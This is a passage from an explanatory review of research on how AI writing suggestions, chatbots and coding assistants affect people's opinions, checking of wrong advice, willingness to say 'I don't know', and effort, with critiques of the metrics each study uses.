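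A general warning may fail because it doesn't tell people which suggestions to distrust, and they still have to read each one. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to AI, he says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neither the warning nor the debriefing required people to record a first answer in this way.

Some people may have adjusted their survey answers to match what they had just written, and nobody knows whether the shift in opinion lasts for weeks. A changed opinion also doesn't prove that someone thought less. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", so they seem unlikely to have scrutinized the bias carefully, but this is indirect evidence of how much they thought.

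Researchers could separate convenience from persuasion more directly by varying how much work it takes to use a suggestion. Everyone would see the same grey text, but writers would be randomly assigned either to insert it with one key or to type it out. If people use the AI's arguments only when inserting them is easy, convenience is the likely reason, but if they use them just as often when they have to type every letter, they have probably taken up the ideas. A survey some weeks later would show whether their opinions had also changed. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) describes a related prototype, in which a writer who asks a chatbot for a revision has to build the reply phrase by phrase using predictive-text buttons.

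### What acceptance logs can and cannot show

The easiest measure to collect is the acceptance rate, the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. The same behaviour can produce very different rates. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indian and 58 American adults wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The 65 people randomly assigned to receive suggestions from GPT-4o saw 12,015 and accepted 1,476, or 12.3%.

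When Agarwal and colleagues averaged the acceptance rates for each task, they got 25% for Indians and 19% for Americans. These averages differ from the pooled rates because people who ignore suggestions tend to see more of them. For example, if one person accepts 10 of 100 suggestions and another accepts 5 of 10, the pooled rate is 14% (15 of 110), but the average of their two rates is 30%.

Many of the rejected suggestions may also have gone unread. In 68.8% of rejections, the suggestion disappeared within half a second, usually because the person kept typing. Leaving those out raises the pooled acceptance rate from 12.3% to about 31%.

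Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much of the final text came from suggestions, counting only characters that survived editing. The share averaged 53% for Indians and 42% for Americans. One could therefore accurately report either that these writers rejected seven in eight suggestions or that AI supplied about half of their text.

Counting the suggested characters that remain in the final text is better than counting key presses, because it accounts for people who accept a suggestion and then rewrite it. But it doesn't measure how much the suggestion influenced them. If someone accepts the exact words they were about to type, those words count as AI text even though the suggestion only saved time. A person may also read a suggestion about cyberbullying, reject it and write a paragraph on cyberbullying in their own words, none of which counts as AI text. Neither measure shows how carefully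 people read a suggestion before accepting it.

Bhat and colleagues sorted the writing and suggestions from 1,291 of the sessions in the 2023 social media experiment into 20 topics to look for influence beyond the accepted text. Seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that it would appear in a person's essay, even after they accounted for accepted text. Some of this link probably reflects the writing's influence on the suggestions, because the software based them on what the person had already typed. For example, someone who starts a sentence about anxiety will see suggestions about mental health. Assigning the topic of each suggestion at random would show whether suggestions change which topics people write about.

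### Comparing the finished texts

Another approach is to test whether suggestions make different people's writing more alike. Researchers use software that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculate the cosine similarity of two lists **a** and **b**:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (length of **a** × length of **b**)

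Similarity scores can range from −1 to 1, with higher scores for more similar texts. Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians' and Americans' essays on the same subject and found an average similarity of 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Essays also became more alike within each country. When only the Indians had suggestions, their essays moved closer to Americans' unaided writing. Americans' essays moved less toward Indians' unaided writing when only the Americans had suggestions.

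Agarwal and colleagues also trained a simple program to guess each writer's country. Suggestions cut its accuracy from 90.6% to 83.5% across all the tasks and from 82.9% to 60% on the leave request, where always guessing the larger group would have been right 55% of the time. Readers could also see some of the changes. Indians who wrote unaided about Diwali often described religious rituals, whereas those with suggestions tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. No Indian without suggestions chose sushi as a favourite food, but it appeared in three essays by those who had them. The software always suggested pizza or sushi first.

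The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The comparison between countries used nearly 7,000 pairs of essays, but only 118 people wrote the essays, and each essay appears in many pairs. Agarwal and colleagues' significance test treated the pairs as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. A fairer test would be to repeatedly shuffle which writers are labelled as having had suggestions and count how often a gap this large appears by chance.

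Greater similarity between texts also does not show that people's thinking converged. If one model supplies about half of everyone's text, their texts will be similar even if their opinions vary as much as before. Similarity can also rise for good reasons, such as when two people correct the same mistake, although grammar did not explain the result here.

A related measure is the distance between a person's text and what they would have written without suggestions. Researchers can't observe that unaided version, so they need a substitute. Arnold and colleagues had the same people write with and without suggestions. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, took essays that people wrote in 2021 and compared revisions by language models with revisions by people, since any edit changes a text somewhat. The models changed the essays more than people did,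 and moved different essays mostly in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models kept the core content when they polished writing, but reduced the variation in its complexity by 21–50%. Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that the models also altered the meaning. Both may be right, because a text can keep its main points while its emphasis or tone changes enough to count as a change in meaning. Both sets of results come from models that rewrote whole texts on instruction, so they do not show how large the effects of autocomplete would be.

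### Assistants that suggest ideas

Newer writing assistants can offer a question or a plot idea instead of the next few words, which in principle leaves more of the thinking to the writer. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, tested this with 15 people who each outlined two stories for 45 minutes. A second person played the AI, choosing and editing suggestions from a language model. The writer received sentences they could insert with a click for one story, and questions and loose proposals they could not insert for the other.

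Writers reported more autonomy and ownership with the proposals, but also more mental demand and time pressure. This fits the idea that a question leaves people to generate their own answer. But the ratings came from only 15 people. Yin and colleagues also did not test writing without suggestions, so they could not tell whether the proposals made people think more than they would have unaided.

They also found that people typed 1.2 times as fast after a suggestion as they did on average, and took this as a sign that suggestions helped writers get unstuck. But the people playing the AI could watch the writers and hear them think aloud, so they may have offered suggestions when someone was struggling. Stuck writers often recover by themselves, so some of the speedup might have happened anyway. Withholding a random share of the suggestions would show how much faster writers recover with help.

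Replacing autocomplete with questions does not guarantee that people will think. *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (2025) compared autocomplete with an assistant that asked Socratic questions. Some participants turned the questions back into next-sentence suggestions and generated few ideas, while others used even dull autocomplete suggestions for brainstorming. Sessions in which most new ideas came from the AI produced the fewest new ideas overall. Sessions in which people mostly ignored the AI's ideas produced almost as many as those in which both the person and the AI contributed. But these patterns depended on how participants chose to write, and some may have let the AI lead because they had little to say.

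Timing is also still a problem. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) tested an assistant that inferred what kind of help people needed during 20–25 minute story-writing sessions. The assistant improved expressiveness but made no significant difference on most other measures, and participants complained about when it intervened and how much control they had.

*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) reports a longer trial in which writers used a customisable assistant for a week. They chose in advance what kinds of support it would offer, so its suggestions were partly requested. They found a suggestion well timed when it matched what they were trying to do at that moment. They also took up suggestions to different degrees instead of simply accepting or rejecting them. A log that records only acceptance and rejection would not distinguish an idea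 that someone thought over and reworked from one they never read.

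## Testing with wrong advice: do people check it, or admit they do not know?

When someone accepts correct advice, the log looks the same whether or not they thought about it. Suppose an assistant correctly tells two people that a train leaves at 9:40. One checks the timetable and the other doesn't, but both write down 9:40. If the assistant says 9:50 instead, only the person who checks is likely to write 9:40. Researchers therefore include some wrong advice, as others have done with rigged calculators, and record how often people adopt it (the follow rate) or reject it (the override rate).

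These tests need a comparison group without advice, because some people would have made the same mistake on their own. They also can't show why someone followed the advice, since a person may check it carefully and still miss the error.

### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who made 9,593 attempts at puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Participants could consult a chatbot beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

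The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. That is a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14, though the paper's abstract gives the loss as 15.

People opened the chatbot on about 54% of puzzles, and its accuracy could affect their answers only on those. The 39.5-point gap between right and wrong advice is an average over all puzzles. It therefore implies a gap of about 74 points on the puzzles where people consulted the chatbot (39.5 ÷ 0.536), which means their success on those puzzles depended mostly on whether the chatbot was right.

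People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77%) than people without it (65%). Their confidence did not clearly fall when they happened to get more wrong advice.

The second experiment tested time pressure. All 485 participants could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, but people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). Under time pressure, people who opened the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles for which it had the right answer, but only 12.1% of those for which it had the wrong one.

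In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot, they overrode its wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling when it was right.

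However, payment and feedback also helped people when they had no advice. On the puzzle without the chatbot, accuracy was 64.2% in the paid group and 42.4% in the other. When the chatbot gave the wrong answer, accuracy was 45.5% and 30.7%, a drop of about 19 points for the paid group and 12 for the other. The paid group rejected more bad advice, but they also had more right answers to lose. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

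### What "cognitive surrender" measures

Shaw and Nave distinguish "cognitive surrender" from cognitive offloading by its lack of scrutiny. When people offload, they delegate part of a task but keep thinking about the whole. Nave told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that a calculator does a specific sum while the person stays in charge of the reasoning.

The experiments did not directly measure how carefully people checked the chatbot's answers. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted every adopted answer as surrender and every correct override as offloading. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would therefore count as having surrendered, while someone who rejected its answer because they already knew the puzzle would count as having offloaded. Still, in the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more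 likely to follow wrong advice, and those who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to, which fits the idea that people who followed wrong advice checked it little.

Accounts of this research say that people followed wrong advice either 80% or 73% of the time. The first figure (79.8%) comes from the first experiment, and the second (73.2%) pools all three. In the pooled data, people overrode the wrong advice and got the right answer 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong the other 7.1%. Both follow rates cover only cases in which someone opened the chatbot. Shaw explains this condition in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, but The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* omits it. Across all the puzzles in the first experiment where the chatbot had a wrong answer ready,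 people consulted it and adopted that answer about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798).

Even this figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people without it got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and it gave the wrong answers that tempt people anyway. The loss of accuracy is a better measure. People consulted the chatbot in 52.8% of cases, so if an unopened chatbot had no effect, the 14-point overall loss implies a loss of about 27 points when they did consult it. Consulting the chatbot therefore led people to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have got right roughly a quarter of the time, even though they followed its advice four times in five.

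Everyone who saw wrong advice in these experiments had asked for advice. People who ask may be less sure of their own answer than those who don't, and so more willing to accept someone else's. A search summary also reaches people who would have worked the problem out themselves. A smaller share of people could therefore follow wrong advice from a search summary than from a chatbot, even if the summary misled more people in total.

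### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People can check the answer to a puzzle by working it out, but they can't do this for many everyday questions. If they can't remember the answer, the sensible response may be to say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied this suspension of judgment in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

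The researchers asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would be likely to invent an answer. In the first experiment, people who could ask a live model declined to answer 6% of the time, compared with 36% for people without AI. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the later experiments used three stored answers per question and showed one at random. When the first experiment was repeated with these stored answers, people with AI declined 3% of the time and people without it 44%.

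Nearly all the stored answers were wrong, but one gave the colour of a cartoon turtle as green, which the researchers listed as acceptable. Another described the red and white football kit as white with dark blue trim, and the researchers also accepted "white" alone. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored between 6% and 11% on average, depending on how the researchers marked the half-right answer about the kit.

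Studies 3 and 4 are the most relevant to preemptive guidance. In Study 3, people had to click to see the AI's answer, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically with the question. In each study, a randomly chosen half of participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
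|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 3 (on request), no money at stake** | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| **Study 3 (on request), money at stake** | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| **Study 4 (automatic), no money at stake** | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| **Study 4 (automatic), money at stake** | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without money at stake, AI advice cut the share of questions people declined to answer by 30 percentage points when they had to ask for it and 33 points when it appeared automatically. The difference is smaller than its standard error of about 4 points. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Participants in Study 3 also requested advice on 5.3 of the six questions, so showing it automatically could add little. In daily life, where people look up only some of the things they wonder about, unrequested answers might make a larger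 difference.

The AI's wrong advice replaced refusals, but it must also have replaced some correct answers that people had or could have reached. In Study 4 without money at stake, people without AI gave about 35 refusals, 27 correct answers and 38 wrong ones per 100 questions. People with AI gave one refusal, seven correct answers and 92 wrong ones. Their overall score was about what they would have got by copying the AI.

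In the second experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, average confidence was 30 for people without AI and 76 for people with it, although those with AI were right only 10% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. Giving these ratings may also have affected people's behaviour, since those without AI declined to answer only 17% of questions, about half the rate in the other experiments.

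Stakes had a small effect on how often people declined to answer, and the effect was similar with and without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would make people decline more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. Stakes also led people to request advice less often and to get more answers right when they had it. Even so, under the payment rule, the answers in Study 4 work out to an average loss over the six questions of about 39 cents with AI and 4 cents without.

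Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know how unreliable it was. If they believed the AI was usually right, it made sense to answer instead of declining, and they had little to check the advice against except their own memories. Although the experiments show that people did not treat a fluent answer as doubtful, they don't show that people would still be less willing to admit ignorance after learning how often an assistant was wrong.

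A further experiment could mix right and wrong advice and tell people after each question whether the AI was right. If people answered when the advice was right but still declined to answer when it was wrong, they would be using the advice while still judging what they know. If they answered equally often either way, seeing an answer would be enough to override that judgment. The experiment should also record whether people look elsewhere for answers, which these experiments did not.

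### Two rates instead of one

A low follow rate on wrong advice is not always a good sign, because someone who ignores all advice has a follow rate of zero. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring two rates together. Each requires a first answer that differs from the advice:

switching rate = cases where the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

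staying rate = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues call these "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions, with these invented results:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong** | Right | 12 | 18 | Switching: 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4 |
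| **Right** | Wrong | 14 | 6 | Staying: 14 ÷ 20 = 0.7 |
| **Right** | Right | 40 | 0 | Not counted |
| **Wrong** | Wrong | 0 | 10 | Not counted |

A simple follow rate on wrong advice would be 16 out of 30, or 53%, but this would count 10 cases where the person had already given the same wrong answer. In the 20 cases where the person had first answered correctly, the advice changed the answer to a wrong one six times, or 30%.

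The table also shows that people's right answers rose from 60 to 66 with the advice, because switching gained them 12 and lost them six. The AI alone would have got 70 right. To beat it, people would have needed to answer correctly despite bad advice more often (14 times here) than they answered wrongly by rejecting good advice (18 times).

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure by asking about 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were real or fake. The researchers picked reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a switching rate of 30% and a staying rate of 72%. The researchers interpret the high staying rate as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

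The two rates together suggest otherwise. There were only two possible answers, so a staying rate of 72% means that people switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Someone who changed their answer at random three times in ten would produce nearly the same figures. The difference between the two switching rates is a simple measure of how well people tell good advice from bad, and here it is only about 2 percentage points. It rose to about 8 points for participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI, because they switched to right advice 39% of the time and their staying rate barely changed.

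Other kinds of explanation can simply make people rely more on the AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised the switching rate but lowered the staying rate. Reporting only one of these rates would have made the examples look either helpful or harmful. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people overrode wrong advice about as often with written explanations (38%) as without them (40%). The explanations made people follow advice somewhat more often, with no clear sign that they got better at spotting errors.

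*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. In 20 of them, participants gave a first answer before seeing advice, at least in part of the experiment. The two rates, like the weight of advice, are therefore hard to apply to preemptive guidance, which comes before people have given an answer. Schemmer and colleagues suggest using other people's answers to estimate what someone would have said unaided.

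A simpler option, which doesn't require a first answer, is to randomly give people right advice, wrong advice or none, and compare the groups. Dividing accuracy with wrong advice by accuracy without advice gives a rough group-level version of the staying rate. This was 69% (31.5 ÷ 45.8) in Shaw and Nave's first experiment and 27% (7.2 ÷ 27.1) in Study 4 of the film experiments, without money at stake. The tasks differed too much to compare the two products or designs fairly. These are net figures, so they don't show how many people the wrong advice happened to help.

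### An accidental test in child welfare

Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used laypeople or online workers rather than specialists. One way to study professionals doing real work is to look for natural errors, which are mistakes a system makes on its own.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found such errors at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. A technical fault set some of the data used to calculate the scores to zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared staff decisions with both the displayed score and the one staff should have seen. Most displayed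 scores were right or nearly right.

Staff seemed to compensate for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been justified. More than half of the investigated cases with an underestimated score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in this range.

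The pattern was less clear for scores that were too high. The highest-risk cases were flagged, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They may have recognised some of the mistakes, but the flag may also have led them to investigate families they would otherwise have left alone.

None of this shows that staff noticed an error. They had the caller's account and the county's records, which still contained the correct information, so they may have judged each case from those and given the score limited weight. But they did not ignore the score completely. Cases whose recalculated scores met the threshold for a flag were more likely to lead to an investigation after the county introduced the tool (71%) than before (58%).

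The fault also affected cases with certain kinds of history, not a random sample, and staff may have found these cases easier to judge. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start with the score would do as well. This matters for search summaries too, since readers have independent information only if they already know something about the subject or open other pages.

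### Planting errors in everyday use

Natural errors are hard to study because researchers can't control when they occur. Researchers can plant errors instead, but this can mislead people about things that matter to them. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a randomised trial of wrong risk scores in child welfare would be unethical. The same objection applies to planting mistakes in answers about medicines, debts or legal deadlines.

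Airport security offers a model for safer tests. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After flagging or clearing the bag, the screener sees a message that the threat was fake. This tests how carefully screeners look, not whether they resist wrong advice. But it shows how people can consent to planted tests without knowing when each one is coming, and how a quick correction can keep a test from causing harm.

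The method also changes what it measures, because screeners who expect fake threats may look harder. This is useful to an airport, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory study of visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed about 30% of targets when targets appeared in 1% of images, compared with 7% when they appeared in half. But extra vigilance would distort a study of how carefully people normally read AI answers.

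The frequency of planted errors also matters. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people without feedback still followed its wrong advice in most cases. Frequent errors probably reduce trust mainly when people find out about them. A field study that planted an error every day and quickly corrected each one would therefore soon be measuring how people treat an assistant they know to be faulty.

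It is better to plant one error per person and recruit more people. If 400 people each read one planted error, the researchers can estimate the share who follow the wrong advice to within about five percentage points. They could also randomly assign some people to see more errors. Comparing responses to the first error with responses to later ones would show how quickly trust declines.

Researchers could also randomise corrections instead of errors. They would look for harmless mistakes a product already makes, such as a wrong release date for a film, and fix them for a random half of users. Everyone would get an answer at least as good as the normal one, and the difference between the groups would show how much the mistakes affect people. Researchers would still leave some known mistakes uncorrected for a while, so if a mistake could cause harm, they should fix it for all users immediately.

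People who received a wrong answer also need a debriefing that identifies the error and gives the right answer. A general notice that "some answers were inaccurate" would leave them unsure which answers were wrong, and could make them doubt correct ones. Even a specific correction may not be enough, since people sometimes keep relying on a claim after learning it is false. Debriefing similarly failed to undo the opinion shift in the autocomplete research. Researchers should therefore ask the same question again a few weeks later and correct anyone who still gives the planted answer.

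## Measuring effort: response times, software logs, self-reports and brain recordings

Tests with wrong advice show whether people caught an error, but not how much work they did before deciding. To measure effort, researchers time people's responses, log what they do in the software, ask them how hard they worked or record their brain activity. These are all indirect measures of deliberation, and each can change for other reasons.

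### What a faster response can mean

Response time is the easiest measure to collect. The software records when a suggestion appeared and when the person acted on it, and researchers usually interpret a short gap as a sign of little thought. But people also respond quickly when a suggestion is clear or concerns something they have just been thinking about. A slow response may mean careful thought, confusion or an interruption such as a phone call.

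In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) timed developers' responses to unrequested advice during their ordinary work. They added a feature to the AI assistant in Fleet, JetBrains' code editor, and 15 professional developers used it for five days on their own projects. The feature offered to improve code after a developer gave the assistant a vague instruction, rejected one of its edits, or committed code (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). A small notice appeared first, and developers saw the suggestion only if they opened it.

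Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers that followed a commit and 46% of the 35 that followed a vague instruction. They opened 31% of the 39 offers that followed a declined edit and actively dismissed 62% of them. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

Developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to accept or copy an unrequested suggestion once it was on the screen, compared with 101.4 seconds for one they had asked for. Kuo and colleagues conclude that well-timed suggestions are easier to interpret. This is plausible, because someone who has just finished a piece of code still has it in mind. But developers could also have been faster because they examined unrequested suggestions less closely. A developer who asks for help has a problem to test the answer against, whereas one who receives an unrequested fix may only check that it looks sensible.

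The two sets of suggestions also differed in content. Example snippets, which developers had to adapt, made up 42% of the requested suggestions and 15% of the unrequested ones. Most of the rest were patches that the editor could apply directly. If this difference explained the whole gap, patches would have to take about 14 seconds and snippets about 220, whether or not developers had asked for them. That contrast seems too large, so the mix of suggestions probably explains only part of the gap.

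The averages also exclude suggestions that developers studied and rejected, as well as any checking after they accepted one, because timing stopped when a developer clicked "Accept" or "Copy". The statistical test is doubtful too. Kuo and colleagues drew 33 sessions at random from each condition and applied a test designed for matched pairs, although the sessions were not naturally paired. Another random draw could have given a different result.

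To tell whether well-timed suggestions are easier to judge or are just checked less carefully, researchers would need to know how often developers caught faulty ones. Kuo and colleagues could not measure this because they collected no code, to protect participants' privacy. Some of the assistant's suggestions were probably faulty, since only 27% of participants rated them as reliable. A follow-up could prepare a review of each commit, plant a harmless fault in some of the reviews, and randomly either show each review at once or hold it until the developer asked for one. If developers caught as many faults in less time when the reviews came unasked, those reviews were easier to judge, whereas if they caught fewer, they were checking less.

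The time people spend on each suggestion can also fall while the total stays about the same. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), 18 computer science students each wrote three small programs, one with an assistant that only answered requests and two with versions that also stepped in unasked. Students spent an average of 34.5 seconds interpreting each response from the request-only assistant, and 19.8 and 18.7 seconds with the proactive versions. But the proactive versions led to about twice as many exchanges. Multiplying the average times by the number of exchanges gives about 5.6 minutes of interpretation per student with the request-only assistant, and 6.7 and 5.4 minutes with the proactive ones. Students did not finish significantly faster with any version. Several worried that they understood their code less well with proactive help, and one said the generated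 code "looks very convincing".

The same experiment shows that software designers can easily misread a pause. Pu and colleagues had programmed the assistant to treat a long pause as a moment of low mental workload, and so a good time to step in. But students said they were usually thinking when they stopped typing.

### What software logs record and miss

Besides timestamps, a code editor's logs can record whether someone edits a suggestion after accepting it, runs tests, opens documentation or undoes a change. Browser logs can record clicks on search results. Each of these actions may be a sign of deliberation, but may also have other explanations.

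| Logged action | Usual interpretation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Editing an accepted suggestion** | The person checked it and improved it | They accepted it unread and then had to repair it |
| **Running tests** | They wanted to know whether the code worked | They run the tests out of habit, whatever they think of the code |
| **Opening another source** | They looked for independent evidence | They did not understand the suggestion |
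| **Undoing a change** | They thought again and changed their mind | They were trying things at random |

The absence of an action is just as ambiguous, because an expert who already knows how a function works has no reason to open its documentation.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to find out what programmers were doing between logged events. Twenty-one programmers completed short tasks with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code whenever they paused. Immediately afterwards, they watched recordings of their sessions and labelled each stretch with one of 12 states, such as writing new code or verifying a suggestion. Verifying suggestions took up the largest share of the average session, at 22.4%.

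Much of this checking happened after people had accepted a suggestion. Programmers sometimes accepted code to view it with coloured highlighting or to see Copilot's next suggestion, and planned to check it later. In these cases they accepted after an average of 3.25 seconds, but the average rose to 15.21 seconds when Mozannar and colleagues included the later checking. A timer that stopped at acceptance would have missed nearly four-fifths of the total. Kuo and colleagues' timer had the same limitation, though nobody knows how much checking it missed.

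Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, but only 18% of those they had checked first. Counting edits as a sign of care would therefore give lower scores to people who checked before accepting. Mozannar and colleagues suggest measuring how much accepted code remains after, say, ten minutes, but like the measures of surviving text in autocomplete studies, this doesn't show whether anyone read the code carefully.

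These labels depend on people's memory of what they were thinking, and each stretch could have only one label. In 2022, Copilot also suggested at most about one function at a time. Coding agents now carry out whole tasks, so programmers have more to check afterwards.

Larger datasets lack this detail. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, logged 1,246 experienced developers for three days as they worked on their own companies' projects. They recorded 4.63 million events, or about 1,240 per person per day. About 40% of these were cursor movements or text selections and another 13% were switches between views, so developers left more traces of reading and navigating than of editing.

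However, the software recorded only the completions that developers accepted. Researchers can't use such logs to calculate an acceptance rate, or to distinguish a developer who considered a suggestion and rejected it from one who never saw any. Logs used to study deliberation should record every suggestion shown, how long it stayed visible and what the user did with it.

Inferring a person's aim from a log is also hard. Li and colleagues gave language models a series of events and asked them to name the developer's aim. The best model working from events alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on its first attempt 13.6% of the time. A system built on GPT-5.4 that could also search the project's code reached 35.6%. Newer models may do better, but the answer key was itself uncertain, because a language model had inferred the aims from the logs and two experts had corrected them. Judging from a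 log how carefully someone pursued an aim is probably even harder.

Li and colleagues also treat some of the events most useful for studying deliberation as noise. In one example, a developer fixing a crash in a login page opened two unrelated files, looked up a related function, added a fix, undid it and wrote a different one. These detours are little help in predicting what the developer will do next, but they may show the developer weighing one fix against another. Logs that a language model generated to imitate developers largely lacked such detours and tended to go straight from opening a file to editing and testing it, so simulated users are a poor guide to how much people ordinarily explore.

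Researchers could make a large log more informative by combining it with Mozannar and colleagues' method. They would log everyone, then ask a random few to replay ten minutes of their own work and label what they were doing. If people labeled 70% of their long pauses before accepting a suggestion as checking, researchers would know roughly how reliably such pauses indicate checking in the rest of the data. They would need to do this separately for people with and without the guidance, since a pause might mean something different in each group.

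### Asking people how hard they worked

The standard questionnaire for mental effort is the 1988 NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. In a common five-question version, people rate how mentally demanding a task was, how hurried they felt, how successful they were, how hard they had to work, and how insecure, discouraged or stressed they felt. Researchers often average the answers, so on a seven-point scale, a three-point fall in stress alone would lower the average by 0.6, even if the person thought just as hard. Studies of deliberation should therefore report the questions about mental demand and hard work separately.

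Other questionnaires ask more directly about thinking. Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, randomly assigned students to write an argument with or without ChatGPT, then asked them about their mental effort, attention, deep processing and strategic thinking. Those with ChatGPT reported significantly less engagement. But participants know whether they had ChatGPT, and some may report how much effort they think people make with or without it, rather than how much they made themselves.

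The best-known survey evidence from real jobs is a 2025 Microsoft study of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues. As summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people who often used generative AI reported less mental effort and described a shift from "doing" to "overseeing". This suggests that AI replaced some of the work of generating answers and left people with more checking. However, frequent users may have had different kinds of work to begin with. People who report that AI reduced their effort also have to imagine how hard the task would have been without it.

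Two studies from May 2026 suggest that people are often wrong about this. Both used 24 small tasks, such as adding up numbers, finding a spelling mistake or reviewing a water bottle, in easier and harder versions. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the larger of the two, included three experiments with 2,691 participants in total.

In the first experiment, one group read the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do each one alone or with AI. They chose AI for 33% of them. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it on 47%. For the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI, but the evidence is indirect. The first group was asked what it preferred, not what it would do, and different people did the tasks. The chatbot was also directly below the answer box,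 and a single prompt counted as use even if someone typed it out of curiosity. Still, the result is a good reason to log AI use instead of asking people about it.

In the second experiment, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take and how much effort they would need. Another sample of 1,001 people did the tasks, either alone or with AI, as chance decided. The averages were as follows, with effort on a scale from 1 to 7:

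| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| **Time alone** | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| **Time with AI** | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| **Time saved** | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
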